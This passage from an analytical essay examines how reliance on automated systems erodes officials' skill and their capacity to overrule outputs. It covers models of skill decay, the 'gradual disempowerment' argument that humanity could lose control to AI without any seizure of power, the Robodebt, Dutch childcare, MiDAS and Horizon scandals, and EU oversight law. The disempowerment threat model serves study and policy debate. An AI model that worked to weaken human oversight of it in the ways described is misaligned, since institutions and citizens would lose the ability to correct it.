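How much skill an official keeps depends on how quickly people learn with practice and how quickly they forget without it. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

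Let S be a tax inspector's skill, from 0 to 1, and let u be the share of returns she decides unaided. Each year, practice closes a fraction au of the gap between her skill and 1, while disuse removes a fraction d(1 − u) of the skill she has. Her skill therefore changes by au(1 − S) − d(1 − u)S. It settles where the two effects cancel, at

S = au / (au + d(1 − u)).

With a = 0.2 and d = 0.1, an inspector who decides half her returns unaided settles at 0.67. If the office gives the software more of the work and she decides only a tenth unaided, she settles at 0.18. The decline is slow enough to miss, since after six years she has fallen only halfway, to 0.42.

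Suppose her accuracy rises in a straight line from 50% at zero skill to 87.5% at full skill. At a skill of 0.67, she is right 75% of the time, like the inspector in the earlier examples. When she disagrees with software that is right 90% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 against her. At a skill of 0.18, she is right about 57% of the time and the odds against her are nearly 7 to 1, so she needs more than twice as much evidence to overrule the same software.

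The result is very sensitive to d, the rate of forgetting. If d is 0.02 instead of 0.1, as it might be for a skill more like riding a bicycle, the inspector who decides a tenth of her returns unaided settles at 0.53. Nobody has measured d for tax inspectors.

### When people delegate whatever the machine does better

In the illustration, the office fixes the share of unaided decisions. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let it respond to performance. Their model has one person with skill s and an AI with fixed skill m, both between 0 and 1. The person delegates a share p of her tasks, so p is 1 − u. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse:

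ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − rps]

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − m)²]

In the first equation, the first term in square brackets is learning from practice, the second is forgetting, and r is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. In the second equation, the squared terms are the person's and the AI's average losses from mistakes, and k sets how quickly she changes her habits. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1. If p never changes, skill settles at the level in the illustration, with r equal to d/a.

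When p does change, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on where she starts, the person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or loses all her skill and delegates everything. For someone exactly as good as the AI, with the paper's default values of m = 0.5 and r = 2, the tipping point is a delegated share of (1 − m)/(1 − m + rm), or one third. She becomes fully skilled if she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks, but loses all her skill if she starts at 40%.

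When r is 0.5, as in the tax inspector's case, the tipping point moves from one third to two thirds. So the form of the equations produces a tipping point, but its location depends on a number that Huang and Vishnoi chose for their example.

They also prove that a better AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to helplessness, and that a person who starts out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than she would have without it. The second result depends on the model's generous assumption that anyone who keeps practising without AI approaches perfection, and therefore overtakes any AI that is less than perfect. An inspector who could never get beyond 80% accuracy, however much she practised, would not overtake software that is right 90% of the time. Delegating to that software might permanently improve her office's decisions and still destroy the office's ability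 to notice the software's mistakes.

The model produces two outcomes only because delegation depends on performance. If a rule fixed the share of work done unaided, an office in this model would have a single stable level of skill, however good the software became.

### Paying for practice while the machine improves

Singh and colleagues model how much practice an employer would choose to give an employee who is worse at the work than the AI. In each of two periods, the employer decides how much of the work to route through her. Involving her lowers output now but preserves skill that the employer will need if the AI fails. The model separates how good the AI's work is when it functions from how often it functions.

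To keep her skill constant, she must take part in a share g/(fq + g) of the work, where q is the AI's probability of failure, f is the rate of learning and g is the rate of erosion. With f = 0.5 and g = 0.3, the values in the paper's examples, that share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The formula expresses Bainbridge's irony. A more reliable system leaves fewer natural occasions for practice, so the employer has to create more of them when the skill seems least worth paying for.

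An employer that expects the AI to become more reliable invests less in skill. It concentrates that investment on its weakest employees, because they gain the most skill by taking part and each gain raises their pay less than it would raise a more skilled colleague's. In the model's last period, it invests nothing in anyone who is worse than the AI, because there is no later period in which their skill would be useful. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may have a similar incentive.

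The results change if employees can move between two employers who pay the same wages, as public bodies with fixed pay scales often do. A job that builds skill then attracts staff, and the employer may invest most in its better employees. But employees can also take their skill elsewhere, as tax inspectors do when they leave for accountancy firms. If employees care little about what a job teaches them, an employer invests less than it would if they couldn't leave.

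Singh and colleagues assume that everyone knows when the AI has failed, and they treat the employee as a backup for those failures. But an official who has to disagree with a system needs her skill when the system appears to be working normally. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for a public body to preserve skill, and it probably understates how much practice such a body should pay for.

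### Why a group may not go back

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of workers who each work either with or without AI. A worker without AI earns an amount equal to her skill, which is at most 1, while every worker with AI earns the same amount b. Workers occasionally look at a colleague and may copy her choice, and they are more likely to do so if she earns more. A worker's skill grows while she works without AI and fades while she works with it.

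A population of experts takes up AI only when AI beats expert work (b above 1). Once everyone has lost their skill, b has to fall well below 1 before they return to working without it. Somebody who gives up AI at that point earns almost nothing at first, and she has to relearn enough to be worth copying before she is tempted to use AI again. With Lambiotte's main settings, the return to expert work succeeds only if b is below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population stays as it started, whether expert or dependent on AI.

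A temporary advantage can therefore have permanent effects. Lambiotte starts with mostly independent workers at b = 0.6, raises b to 1.2 for a while, perhaps because a vendor is offering low prices, and then returns it to 0.6. Workers in these simulations occasionally change their habits at random. The population always recovers after 15 units of time at the higher level but never after 17, even though AI-assisted work is once again much worse than an expert's.

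Lambiotte suggests that 16 time units might be about four months, if workers reconsider their habits weekly. But the same settings imply that skills adapt in about five weeks, which is hard to believe for a judge. If a judge's skills take five years to adapt and she reconsiders her habits once a year, 16 units would be 16 years.

Average skill doesn't predict the outcome. In one set of runs, 70% of workers used AI and average skill was 0.6 in every case, yet some populations returned to independent work and others became entirely dependent. The outcome depended on who had the skill. A given amount counted about three times as much among people still working without AI as among AI users, whose skill was fading. A ministry may therefore be falsely reassured if it counts how many of its economists could once build a forecast by hand, rather than how many still work without AI.

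How fast people relearn determines whether a dependent population can recover on its own, and how fast they forget determines how easily it becomes dependent. This suggests that quick retraining may be more useful than slowing the decline. But the model doesn't include an employer, such as the head of an agency, who can order everyone back to unaided work on the same day. That order would solve the problem of having nobody to copy, but the staff would still have to relearn the job.

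### Which numbers are assumptions

| Model | Values chosen for the examples |
|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | AI skill 0.5; forgetting twice as strong as learning; speed of changing habits 3 |
| Singh and colleagues | Learning rate 0.5; erosion rate 0.3; AI fails 45% of the time, later 35% |
| Lambiotte | Skills adapt at 0.2 times the rate at which workers reconsider; strength of imitation 0.8; random changes of habit 2% |

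None of these values was measured in people at work. The models are useful for working out what follows if skill depends on practice and practice depends on performance, but a court can't use them to estimate how many years it has before it loses the capacity to disagree.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) report that human ability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human capability, and that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of that ability. To get these figures, they fitted a rate of forgetting to one observation each from education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation. A curve with one adjustable number can always fit a single point, and they concede that these fits leave no degrees of freedom to test the model.

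The observations are doubtful too. Park and colleagues treat a test that 38% of pilots failed as evidence of a 38% loss of ability. They also treat a correlation between satellite navigation and memory as a 30% loss, although a correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline. They then fit the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things rose over the same twenty years, and the last scores come from just after the pandemic. The 85% threshold is therefore a result about their simulation, and no institution should plan around it.

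### From officials to institutions

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its staff get any worse, because the people who have the skill retire. If 8% of a tax office's inspectors leave each year, 43% of those who once worked without the software will still be there after ten years, and 19% after twenty. The endoscopy studies can't detect this loss because they followed doctors who already knew the job.

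Replacement inspectors may never learn to judge returns themselves. Beginners used to start on simple returns, but those are the first ones an office hands to software. The hard cases that remain are a poor place to start. Researchers who study medical training call the result never-skilling. A training course cannot easily fill the gap, because it needs teachers who have done the work and cases whose right answers somebody established independently of the software. If the answers on file are the software's own output, the course will teach new inspectors to predict that output.

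Budgets also erode the capacity to disagree. Suppose a unit of analysts costs £1 million a year and would prevent £30 million of damage when the forecasting system goes badly wrong, which has a 5% chance of happening in any year. The unit prevents an average of £1.5 million of damage a year, which is more than it costs. But an official who runs the budget for four years has only about a 19% chance of seeing it prevent any. She is far more likely to see analysts whose work agrees with the system's, and to conclude that they are redundant. The same problem can arise without AI. Congress saved money immediately when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, but the loss was hard to measure.

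The loss of records is harder to notice. Once every decision starts from the software's output, an office no longer collects the unaided answers that would show when an inspector should overrule the software. It also can't tell whether its staff are getting worse. Researchers could measure the drop in Poland only because the centres kept doing some examinations without AI and recording the results.

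Fear of blame also pushes officials to defer to the system, because they can point to its recommendation if a decision goes wrong. As overrides become rarer, each one attracts more attention. If an office investigates only the overrides that turn out badly, even an official with good judgement will stop overriding the system, and her colleagues will lose the chance to learn from the overrides that were right.

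These channels can reinforce one another, but no published study seems to have followed a court or ministry through all of them. There are also counterexamples, such as the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters, whose lead over the European rain model grew. They forecast often, learned the results quickly and had to publish their own forecasts.

An institution may not need all its old skills. Few tax offices still need staff who can do long division quickly. A county with a good statistician and reliable records of outcomes might detect a fault in a bail score sooner than forty judges who could set bail without the score. The ability to disagree with the system can move from the people who decide cases to the people who test it. But the testers won't know that a particular defendant was in hospital, and someone still has to be able to recognise that it matters.

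### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control over their future even if no AI system seizes power and no institution intends that outcome.

They start from the idea that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A government depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it can't ignore them for long. Firms need workers and customers. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but they work better when people have something to withhold. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions need people less. Each institution that replaces people gains an advantage, which puts pressure on the others to follow.

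The effects can then spread to politics. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a state that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters. Elections may continue, but the public, like the bail court, would keep its authority while losing the information, skill and bargaining power that made that authority useful.

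Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies the argument to government departments. He argues that visible crises draw money and analysts away from long-term work until a department can no longer form its own view and has to rely on AI, and that this reliance weakens it further. The diversion of resources is familiar from ordinary politics. Sahoo also states that human capacity would decay beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These figures come from a simulation whose equations assume the feedback he describes, so they are not evidence of how long the decline would take in a real government.

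Critics of gradual disempowerment object that AI could also strengthen the people it is supposed to sideline. If systems reliably do what their users want, a member of parliament with a good AI adviser could challenge a treasury forecast she could not have examined before, and citizens could use their own systems to spot policies that were taking power away from them. The critics doubt that people who could see this happening would let it continue. Defenders of the argument reply that knowing about a problem doesn't solve it if anyone who acts alone loses out. A firm may understand that replacing its workers weakens the public, and still replace them because its competitors will replace theirs.

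Another objection is that people without economic power often keep their rights. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and have considerable influence. Norway gets a lot of revenue from oil and remains a democracy. Other oil states have treated their citizens much worse, though, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The comparison suggests that early safeguards can last, but not that they would survive if nearly everyone became economically unnecessary at once.

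The argument from competition is also weaker for public bodies than for firms. A court that insists on hearing defendants properly won't lose them to a faster court. Backlogs and tight budgets push it to delegate, and a legislature can relieve both if it is willing to pay.

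## Public bodies that failed to reject wrong outputs

Nobody has tracked a ministry as it slowly lost skill, but inquiries and courts have reconstructed how public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain kept acting on wrong outputs for years. Their systems were far cruder than an AI forecaster, and most didn't predict anything. But in each case, people with the power to reject the outputs had good reason to and didn't.

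### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earned in each fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a scheme to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Its software took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had declared, and they didn't disprove it, the government claimed a debt.

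Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and lives on benefits for the other half. He reports all of this correctly. His A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so he seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, he appears to owe A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, when he owes nothing. The average would be the same whenever in the year he earned the money, so it is no better evidence about a particular fortnight than the crowd figures were about a particular spectator at the rodeo.

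*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commission's overview as reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, compares the scheme with earlier checks. Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when they needed them. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for wages from five years earlier, although the government's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In a pilot, only about 40% of people responded, so officials could expect the software to average the income of most of the rest.

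Two departments shared responsibility for the system. In late 2014, lawyers at the department in charge of benefits policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department that made the payments went ahead anyway, and the proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The national ombudsman investigated, but officials gave him a false account of why the 2014 warning no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that the system produced accurate debts, and ministers used his report to answer critics.

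Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals did reject the outputs. They began to question income averaging in 2016, and Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the first of five rulings against it on March 8, 2017, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The payments department corrected the debts in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal the rulings, and an appeal would have made them public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In August 2018 a law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, and officials left it as a draft.

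Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. The department recalculated one of their debts as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that an average couldn't prove a debt without further evidence. The government gave up the method two months later.

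Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In that judgment, the court approved up to A$548.5 million in compensation and costs, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. The scheme was meant to save money, but it had already cost the government about A$565 million when AIhub published *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

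Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (2023) suggests automation bias and a craving for certainty as partial explanations. These may fit some of the junior staff, but not the senior officials who had read the legal advice. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge saw little evidence that senior people had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission later obtained many documents that he hadn't seen. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible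 evidence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax office used to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but as Cofone points out, they couldn't see why those applications had scored high.

The score predicted inaccuracy, but the office treated inaccuracy as fraud. According to NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice* (2020), from 2012 the office regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the costs, and took back benefits without giving reasons. It also treated dual nationality as suspicious. For years it interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid her own €200 must repay the entire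 €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019.

Some people inside the government did object. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of several hundred families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote an internal memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors didn't act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. It took journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, a few persistent members of parliament and the parents' lawyers to expose the affair. (SyRI, which a Dutch court stopped in 2020, was a separate system for detecting fraud.)

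The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 and promised each affected family at least €30,000, as Dutch News reported in *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). Early counts were of at least 10,000 people labelled as fraudsters. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of falsely accused parents in the tens of thousands.

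*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, blamed every branch of government. Parliament had passed bad laws and pushed for a tough approach, the administration had acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts had known about the devastating results and ignored them. The report also found that the prospect of recovering money gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none. It concluded that unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse, but most of its criticism concerns the law and the people who applied it. Even if the model had perfectly predicted which forms were inaccurate, the office would still have ruined parents for small mistakes.

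### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

MiDAS, a $47 million computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency, determined by itself that claimants had committed fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. It checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could record the case as fraud without any employee looking at it. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds, as the State of Michigan acknowledged in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

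When the state later checked findings that no human had reviewed, 93% were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A later review found that about 44% were wrong where staff had played some part, so staff involvement didn't guarantee a sound decision. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

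The agency was in the best position to reject the findings, and it had an early warning from appeals. Lawyers at a University of Michigan clinic noticed that their clients kept winning. But most people didn't appeal, often because they hadn't seen the notice in time. Claimants' lawyers brought a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and the fully automatic findings ended that summer.

Michigan Public (2022) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The state repaid what it had taken but resisted paying damages. In 2019, Michigan's supreme court rejected the state's argument that the claimants had sued too late (Gorchow, 2019, *Those Wronged By Unemployment System Get Their Chance*). The case ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

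### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When sub-postmasters, the contractors who ran the branches, counted less than that, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted them itself for theft or false accounting. Software faults caused some of these shortfalls.

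Fujitsu's engineers knew about faults in Horizon from its early years. *Computer Weekly* published sub-postmasters' stories in 2009. In July 2013 independent investigators reported defects, and a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped most prosecutions but kept defending the software and the old convictions for years. A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could have caused their shortfalls.

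Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions at once in May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the affair a national scandal. The chairman of the public inquiry sees a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of the scandal, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that victims still faced a slow and adversarial compensation process in April 2026.

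The criminal courts could have rejected Horizon's figures, but a change in the rules of evidence made this less likely. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought this requirement impractical and recommended repeal, partly because it believed that most computer errors were obvious or came from data entry. After the repeal, courts returned to an older presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

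A defendant therefore has to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove there wasn't one. Sub-postmasters could hardly do this, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of those records before her 2010 trial. Judges let the trial go ahead without them, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

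The presumption also rests on confusing how often the software is right overall with how likely it is to be right when it reports a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall once in 50,000 times. It is right 99.998% of the time but still produces about ten false shortfalls a year. If ten sub-postmasters a year steal money, an unexplained shortfall is about as likely to come from the software as from theft. Almost any test of Horizon's general reliability would have been reassuring, but the Post Office prosecuted only when there was a shortfall, and a software error was more likely in those cases.

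Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, points out that computer scientists themselves do not presume that all software is reliable. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, wants the prosecution and the software's developers to bear the burden of proving reliability. The ministry has worried that proving every device reliable would slow trials. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the ministry might treat ordinary digital material, such as text messages, differently from evidence that software has generated. That would spare courts a lot of pointless argument, but the distinction is hard to make because the police also use software to extract messages from phones.

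The ministry's call for evidence closed in 2025. The government that issued it left office in 2026, and no decision seems to have followed, so the presumption still applies. In January 2026 the government committed to modernising the rules on what prosecutors must disclose, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026). Disclosure may matter as much as the presumption. The Post Office broke its existing duty to hand over evidence that would help the defence. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty to lesser charges to avoid prison, so no court tested the figures in their cases.

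### Why the errors lasted

In all four countries, the citizen had to disprove the output. That saved the agencies work but hid their mistakes, because a person who had moved house, lost her payslips or been too frightened to reply looked the same in the records as one who had no defence.

The agencies' own figures therefore made wrong outputs look like successes. They counted false debts as money saved and false findings of fraud as fraud detected. When a sub-postmaster used his savings to cover a shortfall that didn't exist, the accounts balanced again. Post Office helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so the callers couldn't see the pattern either. Bail courts lack information about the people they jail, but these agencies could have collected the information they were missing fairly cheaply. The Australian government could have found out what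 averaging did by taking a random sample of a few hundred debts and calling each employer.

Robodebt's income averaging was what Raz would call a clear mistake, one that anybody can see without redoing the calculation, and the government's lawyers saw it before the scheme began. Australia had three of the four parts of the competence to disagree, namely authority, information and skill, although they were in different offices. It lacked the fourth, incentive. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the warnings went to the people who had promised those savings. The four affairs are therefore fairly strong evidence that skilled people may be unable to prevent errors if their superiors don't want to hear from them, but weak evidence that automation erodes skill.

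The people who stopped the errors had no stake in the savings. They weren't always quick, and courts were part of the problem in both England and the Netherlands. In England, one difference was that the criminal courts tried sub-postmasters one at a time, so each shortfall looked like an isolated problem, while the High Court heard the claims of 555 of them together and ordered the release of Fujitsu's records. Carney's rulings also show that a correct decision in a single case may change nothing else if the agency can keep it quiet.

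The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings, that departments let independent experts examine their algorithms, and that managers respond to what front-line staff tell them. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

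### Outputs that officials rejected in time

Successful rejections are harder to find because public inquiries investigate failures. One of the best documented occurred on November 9, 1979, when screens at several American military command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and within minutes concluded that the warning was false. They had a separate source of information, knew how to use it, and had an extremely strong reason to get the answer right.

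In a case closer to the Dutch affair, Amsterdam spent years building a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and took unusual care to make it fair. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications alongside its caseworkers. The model was biased against different groups from the ones its designers had worried about, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city dropped it. The city could compare the two only because its caseworkers were still choosing applications to investigate themselves.

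### Whether accuracy would have helped

These cases became known because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often public bodies fail in this way. Some agencies have presumably quietly fixed similar faults, and others may still be making mistakes that no journalist has found. Hindsight is also a problem, because an inquiry that knows the outcome will pick the one correct memo out of thousands, while the officials who received it may have had ten others that week warning of things that never happened.

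It is also unclear what the failures of crude systems imply about very good ones. A more accurate system would hurt fewer people. Robodebt's flaw was so simple that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot it, according to The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026). A current model could read payslips, ask an employer for dates and explain a debt in plain language, and this would have prevented many of the errors.

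When a system makes fewer errors, the remaining ones could be harder to notice. Suppose an agency sends out 800,000 debts, and half of the people who don't owe the money complain, along with 5% of those who do. If 30% of the debts are wrong, the agency gets 148,000 complaints, of which 81% are justified, and an official who reads a few dozen will see that something is badly wrong. If only 1% of the debts are wrong, it gets about 43,600 complaints, of which 9% are justified. The same official will learn, correctly, that most people who complain do owe the money. She may then stop reading carefully, which would make it harder for the 8,000 people with wrong debts to persuade anyone. That is still far better than 240,000 wrong debts, but those 8,000 people would need a better way to challenge their debts than Robodebt's victims had.

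An official who wants a particular answer can also defend it more easily if it comes from a system with a reputation for being right. The Point describes how Tasmania's treasury questioned the number of jobs a hotel developer had promised, while planning officials said they had found it reasonable after consulting Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant.

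## What the law asks of human reviewers and of courts that review models

Legislators have mostly tried to prevent failures like these by requiring a person to check the machine. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. He included the last ten because the scores were controversial, so the sample isn't random.

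He sorted the policies into three groups by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and many of these also let people request a human review of their case. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition for important decisions. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. Together, they call for a reviewer who can reject the output, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the system.

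Green first finds little evidence that people can do what the law asks of them. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often override systems in ways that make decisions worse, explanations can increase their trust in wrong outputs, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias. This fairly describes most experiments, but it is too pessimistic about officials with their own sources of information, such as the Allegheny hotline staff, whom Green mentions as an exception. The text of a statute can show that an official must review a score, but not whether she has the skill and working conditions to do it.

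His second finding is that these policies make bad systems easier to adopt and shift the blame to people when the systems fail. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An agency can therefore praise a system for outperforming people and still blame a person for not correcting it.

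### When a decision counts as automated

The best-known rule in Green's first group is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions required for a contract, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore authorise its tax office to detect fraud automatically, but a taxpayer would still have the right to ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

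Under official guidance, a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if its human review is only a token one. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

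The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's view that it hadn't made the decision, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

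The court treated a prediction as a decision because the people who received it nearly always acted on it. The case concerned a private company, and the court didn't specify how much reliance turns a prediction into a decision. But a ministry can no longer safely assume that an official's signature is enough to avoid Article 22.

How often officials disagree with the system is a poor measure of reliance, because an inspector should hardly ever overrule very accurate software. Green reports that European and British guidance uses something like this measure, warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Suppose an inspector reads every return carefully and finds that the software missed a decisive fact in one of every hundred. She agrees with it 99% of the time, while a colleague who signs everything unread agrees 100% of the time. A regulator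 who saw only those two figures would suspect both of them. An office could also improve its figures by telling staff to overrule a few correct outputs each week. To distinguish the two inspectors, the regulator would have to find out what each of them read and whether either notices when the software is wrong.

The wording of Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that under a European Commission proposal, the article would no longer be treated as a prohibition with limited exceptions. This matters because, under the SCHUFA judgment, the prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states did not include the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026),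 but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Judges can also stop a system without deciding whether its outputs count as decisions. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, which combined data from many Dutch public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A flag could lead to an investigation, but officials decided whether to impose a penalty. The government wouldn't reveal the risk model or its indicators, partly because fraudsters might learn to avoid them. The court found that the legislation violated the right to private life because it was too opaque to check and didn't require the government to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court left open whether Article 22 applied. It also didn't find that SyRI was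 inaccurate, which would have been very hard to establish without the model.

### The reviewer the AI Act expects

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about the reviewer, and it is unusual in naming a psychological bias. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that reviewers can do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
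- stay aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular situation;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign the review to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

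These duties cover authority, information and skill, but barely address incentive, the fourth part of the competence to disagree. A reviewer in a benefits office could have excellent training and a working override button, and still know that her manager counts only how many files she closes. Robodebt failed mainly because of incentives, and an agency with the same incentives could formally comply with much of Article 14.

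It is also strange to regulate automation bias through the company that makes the software. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give more time to a caseworker who has four minutes per file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard yet for when oversight is effective or when a reviewer understands a system's limits well enough. An inspector could test whether reviewers know about automation bias, but passing wouldn't show that they correct the system's errors. The Greek teachers, who distrusted AI, would probably have passed such a test, yet they left more of its harsh errors uncorrected.

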